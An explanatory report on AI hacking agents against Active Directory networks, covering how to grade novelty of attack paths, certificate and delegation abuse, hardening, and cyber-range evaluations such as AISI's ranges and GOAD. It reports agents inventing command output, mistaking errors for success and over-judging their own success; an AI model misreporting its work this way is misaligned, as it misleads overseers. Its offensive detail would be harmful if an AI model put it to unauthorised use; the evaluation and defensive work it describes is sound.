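# Known Techniques and New Attack Paths: How to Tell What an AI Hacking Agent Has Found

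## What is the difference between repeating known attack techniques and finding a new attack path?

An AI hacking agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands on computers and act on the results. Suppose two such agents attack identical copies of a company's network and both gain control of the same administrator account. One follows a route described in public tutorials, and the other takes a route that the network's owners had never listed as a threat. A test that counts captured accounts gives both agents the same score. But the owners could have closed the first route by following published advice, while nothing they had in writing would have led them to the second.

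### Agents, ranges and Active Directory

A language model on its own only produces text, so somebody has to carry out what it proposes. With PentestGPT, an early system for penetration testing (attacking a client's network with permission, to find its weaknesses), a person typed in the commands that the model suggested and copied the results back. An agent does both steps itself. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) attributes this difference to tools that the model can call, feedback from the system under attack, and a memory that lasts through the whole operation. The software that supplies these is called the scaffold.

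*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes a prototype that is a simple example. Its scaffold has the model write its plan as a to-do list and choose the next task from it. The model then issues commands to a Linux machine inside the target network, reads the output, tries to exploit any weakness it finds, and revises the list before choosing again. In one run the agent took over a user's account in two steps. It obtained data encrypted with the user's password, which the network sent without first verifying the requester's identity, and then guessed passwords until one matched. People chose the target, but nobody intervened during the attack.

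Researchers mostly test such agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for attack and defence exercises. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its own ranges as expert-built networks whose weaknesses form sequential attack chains. Such a range contains a planted path, a route to the goal that the builders put there on purpose. Builders can also leave out the planted path, as AISI did with the range in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

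Many of these simulated networks run on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts, computers and permissions. Happe and Cito call Active Directory networks ubiquitous in business and a frequent target of ransomware. Every employee and computer has an account in the directory, as do many programs that run unattended. A domain is a set of accounts and computers under one directory and one group of administrators. Servers called domain controllers hold the directory and check logins. A forest is one or more domains with a common configuration, and an organisation may run several forests to keep an intruder in one from reaching the others. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Zero Energy has three forests, for corporate, management and research systems. The agents' target was the administrator account of the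 research domain.

Control of a domain is the usual goal because the other machines in it rely on the domain controllers to verify who is logging in. Whoever runs the controllers can act as any user and change the permissions that protect everything else. Penetration testers therefore tend to target the domain or forest administrator account, which has the most extensive rights in the network. Happe and Cito explain that testers often start inside the network, on the assumption that a real attacker will eventually get in.

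### Techniques and paths

An attack technique is one kind of hostile action, such as stealing a stored credential. The American non-profit MITRE maintains the standard catalogue, ATT&CK, which it describes as "grounded in real-world observations" (MITRE, 2026). ATT&CK has three levels. A tactic is the attacker's purpose at some stage, such as obtaining credentials. A technique is a way of achieving that purpose, and a procedure is an example of how an attacker might carry out the technique. The security vendor SCYTHE counted 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques in the part of version 19 that covers business networks.

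An attack path is a sequence of techniques that leads from a starting position in a network to a goal. The order matters because each step has to provide something the next one needs, such as a password or permission to change another account.

A few hundred techniques can produce an enormous number of attack paths. Suppose a network has a starting account, a goal and ten accounts in between, and the holder of any account can take over any other with the same documented technique. The number of routes through k of the ten intermediate accounts, in any order and without repeats, is 10!/(10 − k)!. Summed over k from 0 to 10, this gives 9,864,101 paths from a single technique. Real networks have far fewer connections per account, but they can have thousands of accounts. SpecterOps (2026) puts the number of attack paths in a large organisation at possibly billions, more than human analysts can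 keep up with. The company sells help with this problem, so the figure deserves some caution, but the arithmetic makes it plausible.

Network owners record only the attack paths that they or their mapping tools consider likely. These are the anticipated paths. Owners work largely from this list when they harden the network, which means removing weaknesses and adding controls.

### Three grades of novelty

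A working scheme with three grades is enough to sort most attacks. It is a convenience for reading test results, and no industry standard.

*Replay* means following a path of documented techniques that a public write-up or the builders of a test have already laid out. For example, if a well-known tutorial for a cyber range gives the location of a shared file containing an administrator's password, an agent that finds the password there has replayed the tutorial. The agent may still need skill, because commands fail, passwords change, and it has to notice when its plan no longer fits the machine it is attacking.

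A *new combination* joins documented techniques into a path that nobody responsible for the network had listed. Suppose that help-desk staff are allowed to reset contractors' passwords. One contractor's account still has rights over a backup server from an old project, and that server holds a copy of a domain controller's disk, which contains everyone's credentials. Each permission looked reasonable to the person who granted it, and each abuse is already documented. The owners assumed a help-desk account could harm only contractors and didn't see that it gave a path to the whole domain. Such paths can also include mistakes in certificate services, the part of Active Directory that issues digital proof of identity, or in delegation, which lets one service act for a user when contacting another.

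A *new technique* is a step that no public source is known to describe. For example, two services might read account names by slightly different rules, so that one checks the identity of one user and the other then grants the rights of a different user. If no catalogue entry, article or conference talk describes this mismatch, an agent that exploits it has done more than recombine known techniques.

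Whether a step looks new depends on how closely one describes it. ATT&CK's entries are broad. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity. All 13,873 actions they recorded fitted a category in the catalogue. This is partly because they picked accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to map. But an entry as broad as "exploitation of remote services" also covers almost every attack on a server, including one that nobody has tried before. Hardly any two intrusions use exactly the same commands, so if steps were compared command by command, almost every intrusion would look new. A sensible test lies between these levels and treats a step as documented if a public source describes the mistaken trust it exploits, even if the machine and commands differ.

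Guru and colleagues also found that they could tell little about how dangerous an attacker was from a list of its techniques. The group they gave the highest possible risk score had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than several low-risk ones. They say the group stood out because its agent chained the stages of an attack together and made its own decisions along the way. This shows autonomy, which is easy to confuse with novelty, but an agent can also follow a known attack path without human help.

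### New to whom?

The three grades compare a path with what people had already written down, so a path's grade depends on whose writing is included. The philosopher Margaret Boden addresses the same problem in *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010). She points out that children have ideas that are new to them but have been in textbooks for years. She calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Historically creative ideas are therefore a subset of psychologically creative ones.

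Boden also counts "unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas" as a form of creativity, provided that some intelligible link connects the ideas. Attack paths meet this condition strictly, because the attack stops if one step fails to produce what the next requires.

Boden's distinction needs a third category here, because attacks have defenders. A path may be new to the agent, to the people who defend the network, or to the whole field. It is hard to establish that a path is new to the agent, because language models learn from vast amounts of public text and some developers deliberately add more. He and colleagues list a system called Cipher, which its developers trained on 300 write-ups of exercises from HackTheBox, a practice site for penetration testers. A path from those write-ups would not be new to Cipher, even on a network it had never encountered. It is easier to check whether a path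 is new to the defenders, provided they wrote down the paths they expected before the agent ran.

Calling an attack new to the field means claiming that nobody has published it before, and one forgotten conference talk can disprove that. The claim also depends on when it is made. Version 20 of ATT&CK, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to 13 October, added techniques that involve AI, as well as a campaign in which attackers used AI to breach Mexican government infrastructure. An action with no ATT&CK entry in September may therefore have had one by November.

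The difference between these kinds of novelty is clearest when a path surprises its defenders even though every step in it was published years ago. In the help-desk example, the surprise comes from facts about one network that no publication could have contained: who may reset whose password, and where the backups are. Engineers at AISI had a similar experience with a route of five chained steps that a model found. They called it "comprehensible but unintuitive" and thought routine review would probably have missed it.

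An attack path from a tutorial will surprise owners who have never read the tutorial. Although the path is new to them, it is still replay because the agent only had to follow it. When both descriptions fit, recording the lower grade is safer.

Calling an attack new can therefore mean several things unless the writer specifies who it is new to. He and colleagues write that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards enables agents to discover "previously undocumented attack strategies". In this kind of training, a program checks whether an attempt succeeded, and the model learns from the outcome instead of imitating experts. A strategy learned this way may well be new to the model, since nobody demonstrated it, but finding out whether it was already known in the field requires a search of the literature.

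British officials have mostly talked about techniques. In May 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected that until 2027 AI would enhance attackers' existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors". *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*, in Professional Security, reports that the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, argued similarly when he launched its 2026 annual review. He said that AI had not created new ways of attacking, but that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at far greater scale and speed. Both statements are compatible with expecting agents to find paths that no defender had listed, because a new path can be a new combination of existing methods.

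### Paths through networks and flaws in programs

Finding an attack path also differs from finding a flaw in a program. A flaw is a mistake by the program's developers that affects everyone who runs that version, and the developers can issue a fix for all of them to install. A path belongs to one network. It results from how the owners set up accounts, permissions and machines, and it can exist even when every program works as intended. No software company can issue a fix for the help-desk route, so the network's owners have to notice it and remove a permission.

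Much real hacking by agents doesn't depend on a software flaw. In November 2026 the NCSC published advice on attack frameworks such as ARTEX, a multi-agent penetration-testing tool that criminals have adopted. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the agency believed these frameworks were getting in through such things as default or leaked credentials and misconfigured infrastructure, rather than through new or even known vulnerabilities. The security firm Infrawatch had tracked 10,848 services running frameworks of this type, on 8,105 machines. The title of the NCSC's own post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), fairly describes this large-scale replay of known techniques.

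A model can reach "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework, in either of two ways. As the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) paraphrases the definition, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out an attack on a protected target when given only a goal. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said the model could, with the right tools and access, find "previously unknown security flaws" and develop new ways to exploit them, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released*. This claim about flaws does not by itself establish that a model can work its way from an ordinary starting position to control of a domain.

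An agent uses both abilities when a flaw supplies one step of a path. An agent that has run out of useful permissions may exploit an error in a server program, take over the server and continue with the credentials it finds there. ATT&CK classifies this under the same technique whether or not anyone already knew of the flaw. If the flaw is unpublished but the kind of error is decades old, such as failing to check the length of input, the agent has found a new flaw without inventing a new technique. It helps to record the flaw and the path separately, because an agent can exploit a new flaw on a route that defenders had anticipated, or gain domain administrator access by an unforeseen route without exploiting any flaw.

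## Which attack paths are left after a network has been hardened?

Hardening mostly closes routes that somebody has noticed, so which paths remain depends on how well the owners have mapped their network. The map is usually a graph whose nodes are accounts, machines and groups of accounts. An edge runs from one node to another if whoever controls the first can take control of the second, and an attack path is a chain of edges. When an administrator withdraws a permission, an edge disappears, along with every path that needed it.

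### From Heat-ray to BloodHound

Attack graphs are much older than AI agents. According to *Thinking in Graphs* (dos Santos, 2026), Phillips and Swiler introduced the idea, and Sheyner and colleagues found a way to generate the graphs automatically. *Heat-ray* (2009) then applied attack graphs to the accounts and permissions of one very large organisation. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, who wrote it, were worried about what they called identity snowball attacks. When someone logs in to a machine, it keeps a digital ticket that lets it act for that person. An intruder who takes over the machine can use the ticket on every other machine where the person has administrative rights, and collect more tickets there.

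Their graph had 351,919 nodes and about 4.5 million edges, built from eight and a half days of records. It had only four kinds of edge: a machine controls the accounts that log in to it, an account has the powers of its groups, and accounts and groups can each have administrative rights over machines. The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random and found that an intruder on any of 981 of them could take over more than 1,000 others.

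Heat-ray looked for small sets of edges whose removal would break the graph into large separate pieces. It proposed removing them to an administrator and learned from the answers which kinds of change were acceptable. Ten rounds produced 9,000 proposals, of which 1,745 were practical, and removing those edges cut the number of dangerous machines from 981 to 41. Two rules of thumb, taking administrative rights away from large groups and restricting where powerful accounts log in, did much worse, leaving over 240 dangerous machines even when used together. Dunagan and colleagues doubted that anyone could reach zero, because people with important administrative duties have to log in somewhere.

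The figure of 41 also covers only four kinds of edge. The model did not include certificates, delegation or software flaws, so an intruder may well have been able to spread widely from more than 41 machines.

BloodHound, which the company SpecterOps maintains, brought this kind of map to ordinary Active Directory networks in 2016. It began with three node types and a few edge types. By August 2025 it had more than 30 node types and 130 edge types, according to SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025). Some edges combine several conditions. For example, an account needs two separate permissions to copy all the credentials from a domain controller, so BloodHound draws that edge only if the account has both.

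### What the maps leave out

A mapping tool can only find paths made of relationships that its developers have programmed it to recognise. BloodHound originally mapped a company's own directory and its Microsoft cloud accounts as two unconnected graphs. Its developers later added edges between accounts that exist in both places and share a password. SpecterOps reports that the new edges revealed many paths to a domain administrator in networks where none had been known. These paths relied on permissions that already existed, but anyone who had listed the anticipated paths from the earlier map would have counted them as surprises.

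In 2025 the developers were still adding Microsoft's two systems for managing employees' devices, SCCM and Intune. This was a large gap, because whoever administers such a system can install software on thousands of machines. Other useful facts, such as a password in a document or an unpublished flaw in a program, may never appear in a directory. In one of SpecterOps' tests, the testers learned from an internal web page, readable by anyone on the network, which group of employees ran the backup application they were after.

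Maps can also contain routes that don't exist. BloodHound used to treat every trust between two forests as a way to take control, although by default a trust only lets users of one forest log in to the other. SpecterOps has since redesigned this part of the model. An owner has to check whether a mapped path works before crediting anyone with closing it.

### The routes that hardening closes first

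Four common weaknesses have well-established remedies.

| Common route | Why it works | Control that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reused administrator passwords | Many machines accept the same local administrator password, so one theft opens them all | A different password for each machine, which software generates and changes regularly |
| Weak service-account passwords | Any user can request a ticket to a service, and the ticket contains data encrypted with a key made from the service's password, so an attacker can test guesses in private | Long random passwords that the directory sets and renews |
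| Unsigned traffic | A server accepts a login exchange that an attacker has passed on from somebody else's computer | Signing, which ties each message to the party that logged in, and similar checks on encrypted connections |
| Missing patches | A program still contains a flaw that its developers have fixed | Prompt updates, and isolation of machines that cannot have them |

These controls work only where owners have switched them on. SpecterOps describes relaying logins as the easiest way to take over machines in a domain, years after Microsoft introduced settings to counter it. Many organisations leave signing optional because they fear that enforcing it everywhere would break older equipment.

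Patching can also leave attack paths open. In July 2024 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in VMware's ESXi, which runs many virtual servers on one physical machine. ESXi gave full control to members of any directory group with a certain name, no matter who had created it. VMware fixed the flaw in version 8 but offered only a workaround for version 7.

Once a network has been thoroughly hardened, most of the remaining attack paths use permissions that someone granted on purpose. For example, errors in certificate services or delegation can let an attacker present someone else's identity and have the directory accept it.

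### Certificates that name the wrong person

A digital certificate ties an identity to a cryptographic key. If the directory accepts a certificate for login, whoever holds the matching key can log in as the person the certificate names. Organisations issue certificates from templates, which set out who may request a certificate, what it can be used for and how the name on it is determined.

The certificate server usually takes the name on a certificate from the requester's directory entry. Some templates let the requester supply the name instead, which is useful for web servers that host several sites and need all their names on one certificate. This is dangerous when ordinary employees may use such a template, nobody has to approve the request, and the certificate is valid for logging in. An employee can then request a certificate in a domain administrator's name and use it to log in as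 that administrator. The server checks that the employee may make requests, but not that the employee is the person named.

*Certified Pre-Owned* (Schroeder and Christensen, 2021) lists this error as ESC1, the first of eight ways to gain higher privileges through certificate services. Several others lead to the same result less directly. An employee may have permission to edit a safe template and so make it unsafe, or may obtain a certificate that allows requests on behalf of other people. The eighth also exploits unsigned traffic. The attacker passes a computer's login on to the web page where the certificate server takes requests, and receives a certificate in that computer's name. A certificate stays valid after its owner changes their password, so the usual response to a stolen login doesn't remove the intruder.

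The list has since doubled to sixteen techniques. SpecterOps' *Certify 2.0* (2025) counts eight published since the original paper, and SpecterOps' public *Certify Documentation* numbers the full set from ESC1 to ESC16. Owners who checked their network against the 2021 list could therefore have missed errors that nobody had yet catalogued.

### Delegation and borrowed identities

Delegation lets one service access another in a user's name. For example, when an employee opens a web application that fetches records from a database, the database should show only the records that employee may see. The web server therefore has to access the database in the employee's name.

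Under Kerberos, the main login system in Active Directory, the user's computer holds a master ticket and exchanges it for separate tickets to individual services. As Dunagan and colleagues explain, a service that receives one of these tickets normally cannot reuse it to pose as the user elsewhere. Delegation is an exception, and Microsoft has introduced three kinds.

With *unconstrained* delegation, the server receives a copy of the master ticket of every user who connects to it, and can act as that user towards any service. This is a mistake because an intruder who controls the server can wait for an administrator to connect, or make a domain controller connect, and then take that account's ticket.

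*Constrained* delegation limits the server to a list of services chosen by an administrator. In one variant, the directory also accepts, without proof, the server's claim that a user has logged in by some other method. An intruder on the server can then connect to a listed service as almost any user, including one who has never used the web application. If that service runs on an important machine, this can be enough to take the machine over.

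In *resource-based* constrained delegation, the target machine's directory entry lists the accounts that may access the machine on behalf of other users. Here the misplaced trust lies in the right to edit that entry, which looks like routine record-keeping. Anyone with that right can add an account of their own to the list and then use it to access the machine as one of its administrators.

Owners can mark their most important accounts as ineligible for delegation. This protects those accounts against impersonation in all three cases, but it leaves every other account exposed.

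### Why administrators miss them

Neither family requires broken software, so an administrator who checks only for missing updates will find nothing wrong. Certificate services are also an optional part of Active Directory, and Schroeder and Christensen found that both attackers and defenders had largely ignored them.

One dangerous but convenient setting lets people choose the name on any certificate request. Schroeder and Christensen suspect that administrators enable it without understanding the consequences, because it "just makes it work", in the words of a blog post they cite. They also cite a 2020 scenario in which an administrator accidentally creates the ESC1 error while adjusting a template.

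Ownership is often unclear as well. SpecterOps observes that responsibility for accounts and permissions tends to fall between the security team and the staff who keep systems running. A delegation setting may have been added for an application that one team installed years ago, and removing it could break something people still use.

In one of the company's tests, such an error let the testers bypass sound protections elsewhere. The client had kept the logins for its backup application separate from Active Directory and required a second proof of identity. The testers began with an ordinary employee's account. A certificate template open to all users let them pose as an administrator of the device-management system and, from there, reach the computer of someone who ran the backups. That person was already logged in to the application, so the testers took over the open session without passing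 the second check.

### How common are these errors?

Schroeder and Christensen wrote in 2021 that they could gain higher privileges through certificate services "in nearly every network so far". TrustFoundry's *Understanding Active Directory Certificate Services* describes the errors in the 2021 paper as still common and lists the first and eighth as the ones its testers meet most often. Both claims come from professional network testers and are good evidence that the errors are common. Neither is based on a random sample, so they don't establish what share of networks has these errors today.

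Figures for whole networks have the same limitation. SpecterOps' *Secure your AI Enterprise* advertises 110 million identities, five billion trust relationships and 650 billion attack paths, or about 5,900 paths per identity. We can't infer much about any one network from this average, because a single permission carelessly granted to a large group can create an enormous number of paths.

None of this applies directly to hardened networks. Schroeder and Christensen published a free auditing tool with their paper, and an owner who has run it and acted on the results should have removed the errors it covers. SpecterOps says one customer removed every path to its most powerful accounts within about six months of the launch of SpecterOps's commercial product, though that includes only the paths the product could recognise at the time. In networks maintained this carefully, the remaining attack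 paths are more likely to rely on errors catalogued after the last audit or on combinations that include a step the tools don't map.

### Counting what is left

A small invented network shows what closing a weakness does. An attacker controls an ordinary employee's account and wants the domain administrator's. There are five routes:

- employee → file server → backup server → domain administrator
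- employee → help-desk account → file server → backup server → domain administrator
- employee → developer's account → file server → backup server → domain administrator
- employee → certificate template → domain administrator
- employee → developer's account → web server with delegation → domain administrator

The file server and the backup server have the same local administrator password, so whoever controls one can control the other. Three of the five routes rely on this. If the owners give the backup server its own password, only the other two routes are left.

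The owners' one change removed 60% of the paths and left two. An attacker needs only one, and the shortest, through the certificate template, is still open. The two remaining paths have no step in common, so closing them takes two more repairs. If the owners' mapping tool detects neither certificate errors nor delegation, it will now report that no path exists.

The example also shows why hardening makes a network a better test of an agent. An agent that could succeed with little more than a stolen password before the repair now has to recognise a dangerous template or a misplaced delegation right.

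### The cost of searching

Finding one of the remaining routes by trial and error could take a very long time. Suppose an attacker has 20 options at each step, only one of which is right, and learns only at the end whether all the choices were correct. Three steps give 20³ = 8,000 sequences, and six give 20⁶ = 64 million. At one minute per sequence, trying them all would take less than six days for three steps and about 122 years for six.

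An attacker who understands Active Directory can rule out many of these options. If that leaves three of the 20 at each step, six steps give only 3⁶ = 729 sequences.

Feedback helps even more. If the attacker can see whether each attempt worked, and keeps any access it gains, six steps take at most 6 × 20 = 120 attempts. Real networks are harder to search, because a step can succeed and still lead nowhere. Suppose two of the 20 options work at each step but only one sequence reaches the goal. An attacker who explores every branch tests 20 options from up to 63 positions (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32), or at most 1,260 attempts. That is about ten times as many as before, but still far fewer than 64 million.

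In Active Directory, an agent can get some of this feedback without attacking anything, because an ordinary account can normally read much of the directory, including the settings of most certificate templates. The agent can search these settings for the ESC1 configuration error if it knows what the error looks like, but otherwise it may read them and see nothing of interest. Hardening makes feedback scarcer because most attempts now fail, and a failure may not reveal which of several necessary conditions was missing.

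Agents also have to keep track of what they have found. Happe and Cito saw theirs go "down rabbit holes", which dos Santos attributes to the lack of an overall view of the network. He gave an agent a database to store its findings as a graph. On an artificial network modelled on a public practice range, one query returned a complete eight-step path. The query is quick because the hard part, establishing each edge in the graph, is already done. The result comes from a single run, and dos Santos did not test how reliably a model can fill in the graph by itself.

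### Obscure errors are still documented

An agent that gets through a hardened network by exploiting a certificate error could have learned the technique from public text, even if the attack may look inventive. The error is numbered in a public list, free software detects it, and an ATT&CK entry covers it. Defenders also have guidance such as CrowdStrike's *Investigating Active Directory Certificate Services Abuse*. dos Santos uses the error as a step in his running example, which goes from a captured login to control of a whole forest.

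Human testers use the same literature. The security podcast 7minsec (2021) described a test in which its host became a domain administrator through certificate services, a route he had never had the chance to use. He ran a published tool and followed the published paper, so the attack was replay under the three grades, even if it surprised his client.

The history of the error also shows how a path's grade can change. In 2019 a player on the practice site HackTheBox solved an exercise in a way its builders had not intended, through a badly configured certificate template. After the player published two posts about it, anyone could have followed the same route by reading them. Schroeder and Christensen cite both posts as earlier work.

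Even specialists can mistake an old technique for a new one. While working on Certify 2.0, the SpecterOps researcher Valdemar Carøe found what he thought was a new way to abuse the right to manage certificate requests. A colleague in the field later pointed out that Carl Sörqvist had already described it in a blog post. Carøe at least knew that he had worked the technique out himself from Microsoft's documentation. An evaluator who sees an agent use an unfamiliar certificate technique doesn't know whether the agent worked it out or had read about it.

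A documented error can still be part of a new combination. In the small network above, an agent might take over the developer's account, find that it can edit a certificate template the owners believed to be safe, and use that template to reach the domain administrator. That route was not among the five. To confirm that it was new to the owners, an evaluator would have to check whether their list of anticipated paths includes the link between the developer and the template.

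## What do tests with a built-in solution measure?

In many tests of hacking agents, the builders work out a solution first and then set up the network so that it works, which gives them a list of anticipated paths from the start. An agent that reaches the goal by the planted path has found a solution the builders already knew.

### How builders lay and score a path

The builders of such a test choose a starting position and a goal, and leave enough weaknesses in the network to connect the two. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) describes two such scenarios on a small Active Directory network. An expert in offensive security planned both scenarios, solved them by hand, and split one solution into nine ordered tasks and the other into ten, according to a follow-up study, *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026).

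Each task has a check for whether the agent succeeded. For example, a task to gain access to a protected folder counts as solved only if the agent has read a particular file there. Other tests hide a flag, a unique piece of text that an agent can obtain only by solving the task.

The simplest score records whether the agent reached the goal. When few agents reach it, most get the same score whether they failed at the first step or the last, so many evaluators also count completed steps. But some steps are much harder than others, and the agent may not take the builders' route. If it finds a shortcut from the fifth step to the goal, the evaluator has to decide how to score the steps it skipped.

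It also matters who does the checking. In *Autonomous Adversary*, another instance of the attacking model judged whether each task was complete. Mamun and colleagues reviewed these verdicts by hand for the runs that used the expert's plan. In the follow-up, Lohrasbi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the explanations behind such verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1. Explanations of failures scored 0.92 for caution, compared with 0.70 for explanations of successes. This suggests that models too readily judge their own attempts successful, although the study had no human grades to check Claude's against.

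### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts inside the network and has to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the planted path as 32 steps in nine milestones, which include stealing credentials, moving between machines and figuring out how an unfamiliar program works. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

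Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At list prices, that cost roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three successful attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps and for most of the lead over Opus 4.6. The other seven averaged about 18 steps.

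A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 full solutions in 10 attempts for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could be luck. If two equally good checkpoints produced nine solutions between them in ten attempts each, they would split them at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial control systems, provides better evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never finished it. But the earlier one had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

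Small errors matter more on a long path. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had the same chance p of success, and one failure ended the attempt, an agent would finish with probability p³². Cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would then double the share of attempts that finish, from 30% to 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty and agents can try again, so these figures aren't estimates for any model. But they show why an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes does so much better on a long path.

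AISI cautions that the network has no active defenders, lacks common defensive tools, and does not penalize agents for actions that would set off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Failures are also hard to interpret. GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

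### A practice network with public answers

The security company Orange Cyberdefense maintains Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a practice network that anyone can install. The network has five virtual machines in three domains and two forests, and its employees are characters from *Game of Thrones*. Its planted errors include reused passwords, unsigned traffic, dangerous certificate templates and careless delegation. The project's website lists users and weaknesses and maps routes through the network, and its creator has published a walkthrough.

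Even so, nobody has a complete list of the routes. Happe and Cito decided against using the maps as a baseline because the maintainers keep adding weaknesses.

Their 2025 prototype, the to-do-list agent described earlier, is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's o1 made the plans and GPT-4o issued the commands. In six two-hour runs, the agent took over one to three accounts per run and five different accounts overall. About 36% of its commands were invalid. One password-guessing program failed 94% of the time because the agent gave it malformed data. On average, the agent left more than six promising leads per run that it had not followed up. Happe and Cito had given it a list of likely usernames, inspired by a similar list in the public walkthrough.

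Since a model might have read about GOAD in training, the researchers searched the logs for shortcuts, such as a password the agent used before finding it. There were none, which rules out the crudest kind of recall. But a model that remembered the walkthrough might try the right techniques in the right order and obtain each password along the way, leaving no such trace. The agent also read a message between two users that contained a possible password but never tried the password, which is slight evidence against recall.

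Happe and Cito (2026), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks? — RCR Report*, explain how to repeat the study, which had grown to five model configurations with six runs each. They are the original researchers, so the report isn't an independent replication, but anyone can check the analysis using their published logs, without building the network. They advise rebuilding GOAD after every run because the agent's actions are destructive. An agent that reused the network might also benefit from access gained in an earlier run.

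By October 2026, agents could exploit almost everything in GOAD with the right scaffold. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, dos Santos (2026) connected nine models to a scaffold called NeuroSploit and counted how many of 14 planted types of technique each could demonstrate, taking the median of three runs. All nine scored between 96% and 100% and took control of all three domains in 118 to 182 minutes, with GPT-6 Astra the fastest.

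He also tested three Claude Opus models without NeuroSploit. They had the same attack tools and starting credentials, plus a description of the network's layout, but covered only 21% to 54% of the techniques. None looked for errors in certificate services or exploited the trust between the two forests, so they missed one of the routes most likely to survive hardening.

NeuroSploit contains written instructions for 22 kinds of Active Directory task and for seven complete attack chains, rather than leaving the method to the model. For example, if a first survey of the network finds a web page for requesting certificates, the software activates the instructions on certificate errors. Dos Santos concludes that the scaffold matters more than the model. His high scores are good evidence of replay because the instructions cover the weaknesses that GOAD's builders planted.

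The unaided models also invented or embellished the output of a command in 39 cases, mistook an error message for success in 35, and assumed that an untested credential worked in another 30. One model spent 47 turns varying an attempt that lacked a necessary setting.

The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper is a single-author preprint and is inconsistent in places. The description of the method gives three runs per unaided model, but the analysis of failures gives nine. Opus 4.7 with NeuroSploit succeeds at one technique in the main results but misses it in a later list. Such errors are probably too small to explain the gap between 54% and 96%.

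### Who supplied the path?

A successful attack requires choosing a route and making each step work. Tests divide these jobs differently between people, software and the model, so two agents with the same score may have contributed very different amounts.

*Incalmo* (2025) introduced a set of 40 test networks, on which leading models were largely unable to complete attacks by themselves. The Incalmo system lets a model plan in broad tasks, such as moving to another machine, which expert-written software then carries out. With this help, successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15, and the choice of model mattered little. Mamun and colleagues object that the system removes a major source of failure from the test, because the model no longer has to recover when a command goes wrong.

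In their own experiment, the model always issued the commands, but who did the planning varied. In one mode, the model received the human expert's list of tasks. In another, it received only the objective and had to write its own task list and criteria for success. In the fully autonomous mode, it explored the network from its starting position and decided what to do as it went.

In the harder scenario, the expert's list revealed most of the path. An administrator had used the same password for a file archive and an account, and the domain controller trusted scripts in a folder that other people could change. The list included looking for an archive and then for a writable folder, steps that a model in autonomous mode had to identify itself.

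Agents completed more tasks with the expert's plan than in the other two modes, though they failed often in all three. The difference roughly measures how much of the path the agents could not work out themselves. It is not exact because the plan both chooses the route and breaks the work into manageable pieces.

In the harder scenario, agents failed even when they were given the expert's complete plan. Lohrasbi and colleagues selected each model's best run with the plan, and none got beyond the seventh of ten tasks. No agent read the protected file it was supposed to retrieve. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so stronger ones might do better now.

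A panel of five AI judges then read the records and chose the main obstacle in each run. When the models planned freely, the judges most often chose planning. When the models had the expert's plan, the judges mostly chose faulty execution in the simpler scenario, but in the harder one they again chose planning for two of the four main models. The plan listed what to achieve next, but the agent still had to work out how. These are the judges' interpretations, and Lohrasbi and colleagues did not test whether removing an obstacle would have let the agent continue.

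| Test | Who chose the route | Who worked out the individual steps |
|---|---|---|
| Happe and Cito's prototype | Model | Model |
| dos Santos, with NeuroSploit | Model and software, using ready-made attack chains | Model, following written instructions |
| *Incalmo* | Model | Expert-written software |
| Mamun and colleagues, expert's plan | Human expert | Model |
| Mamun and colleagues, autonomous mode | Model | Model |

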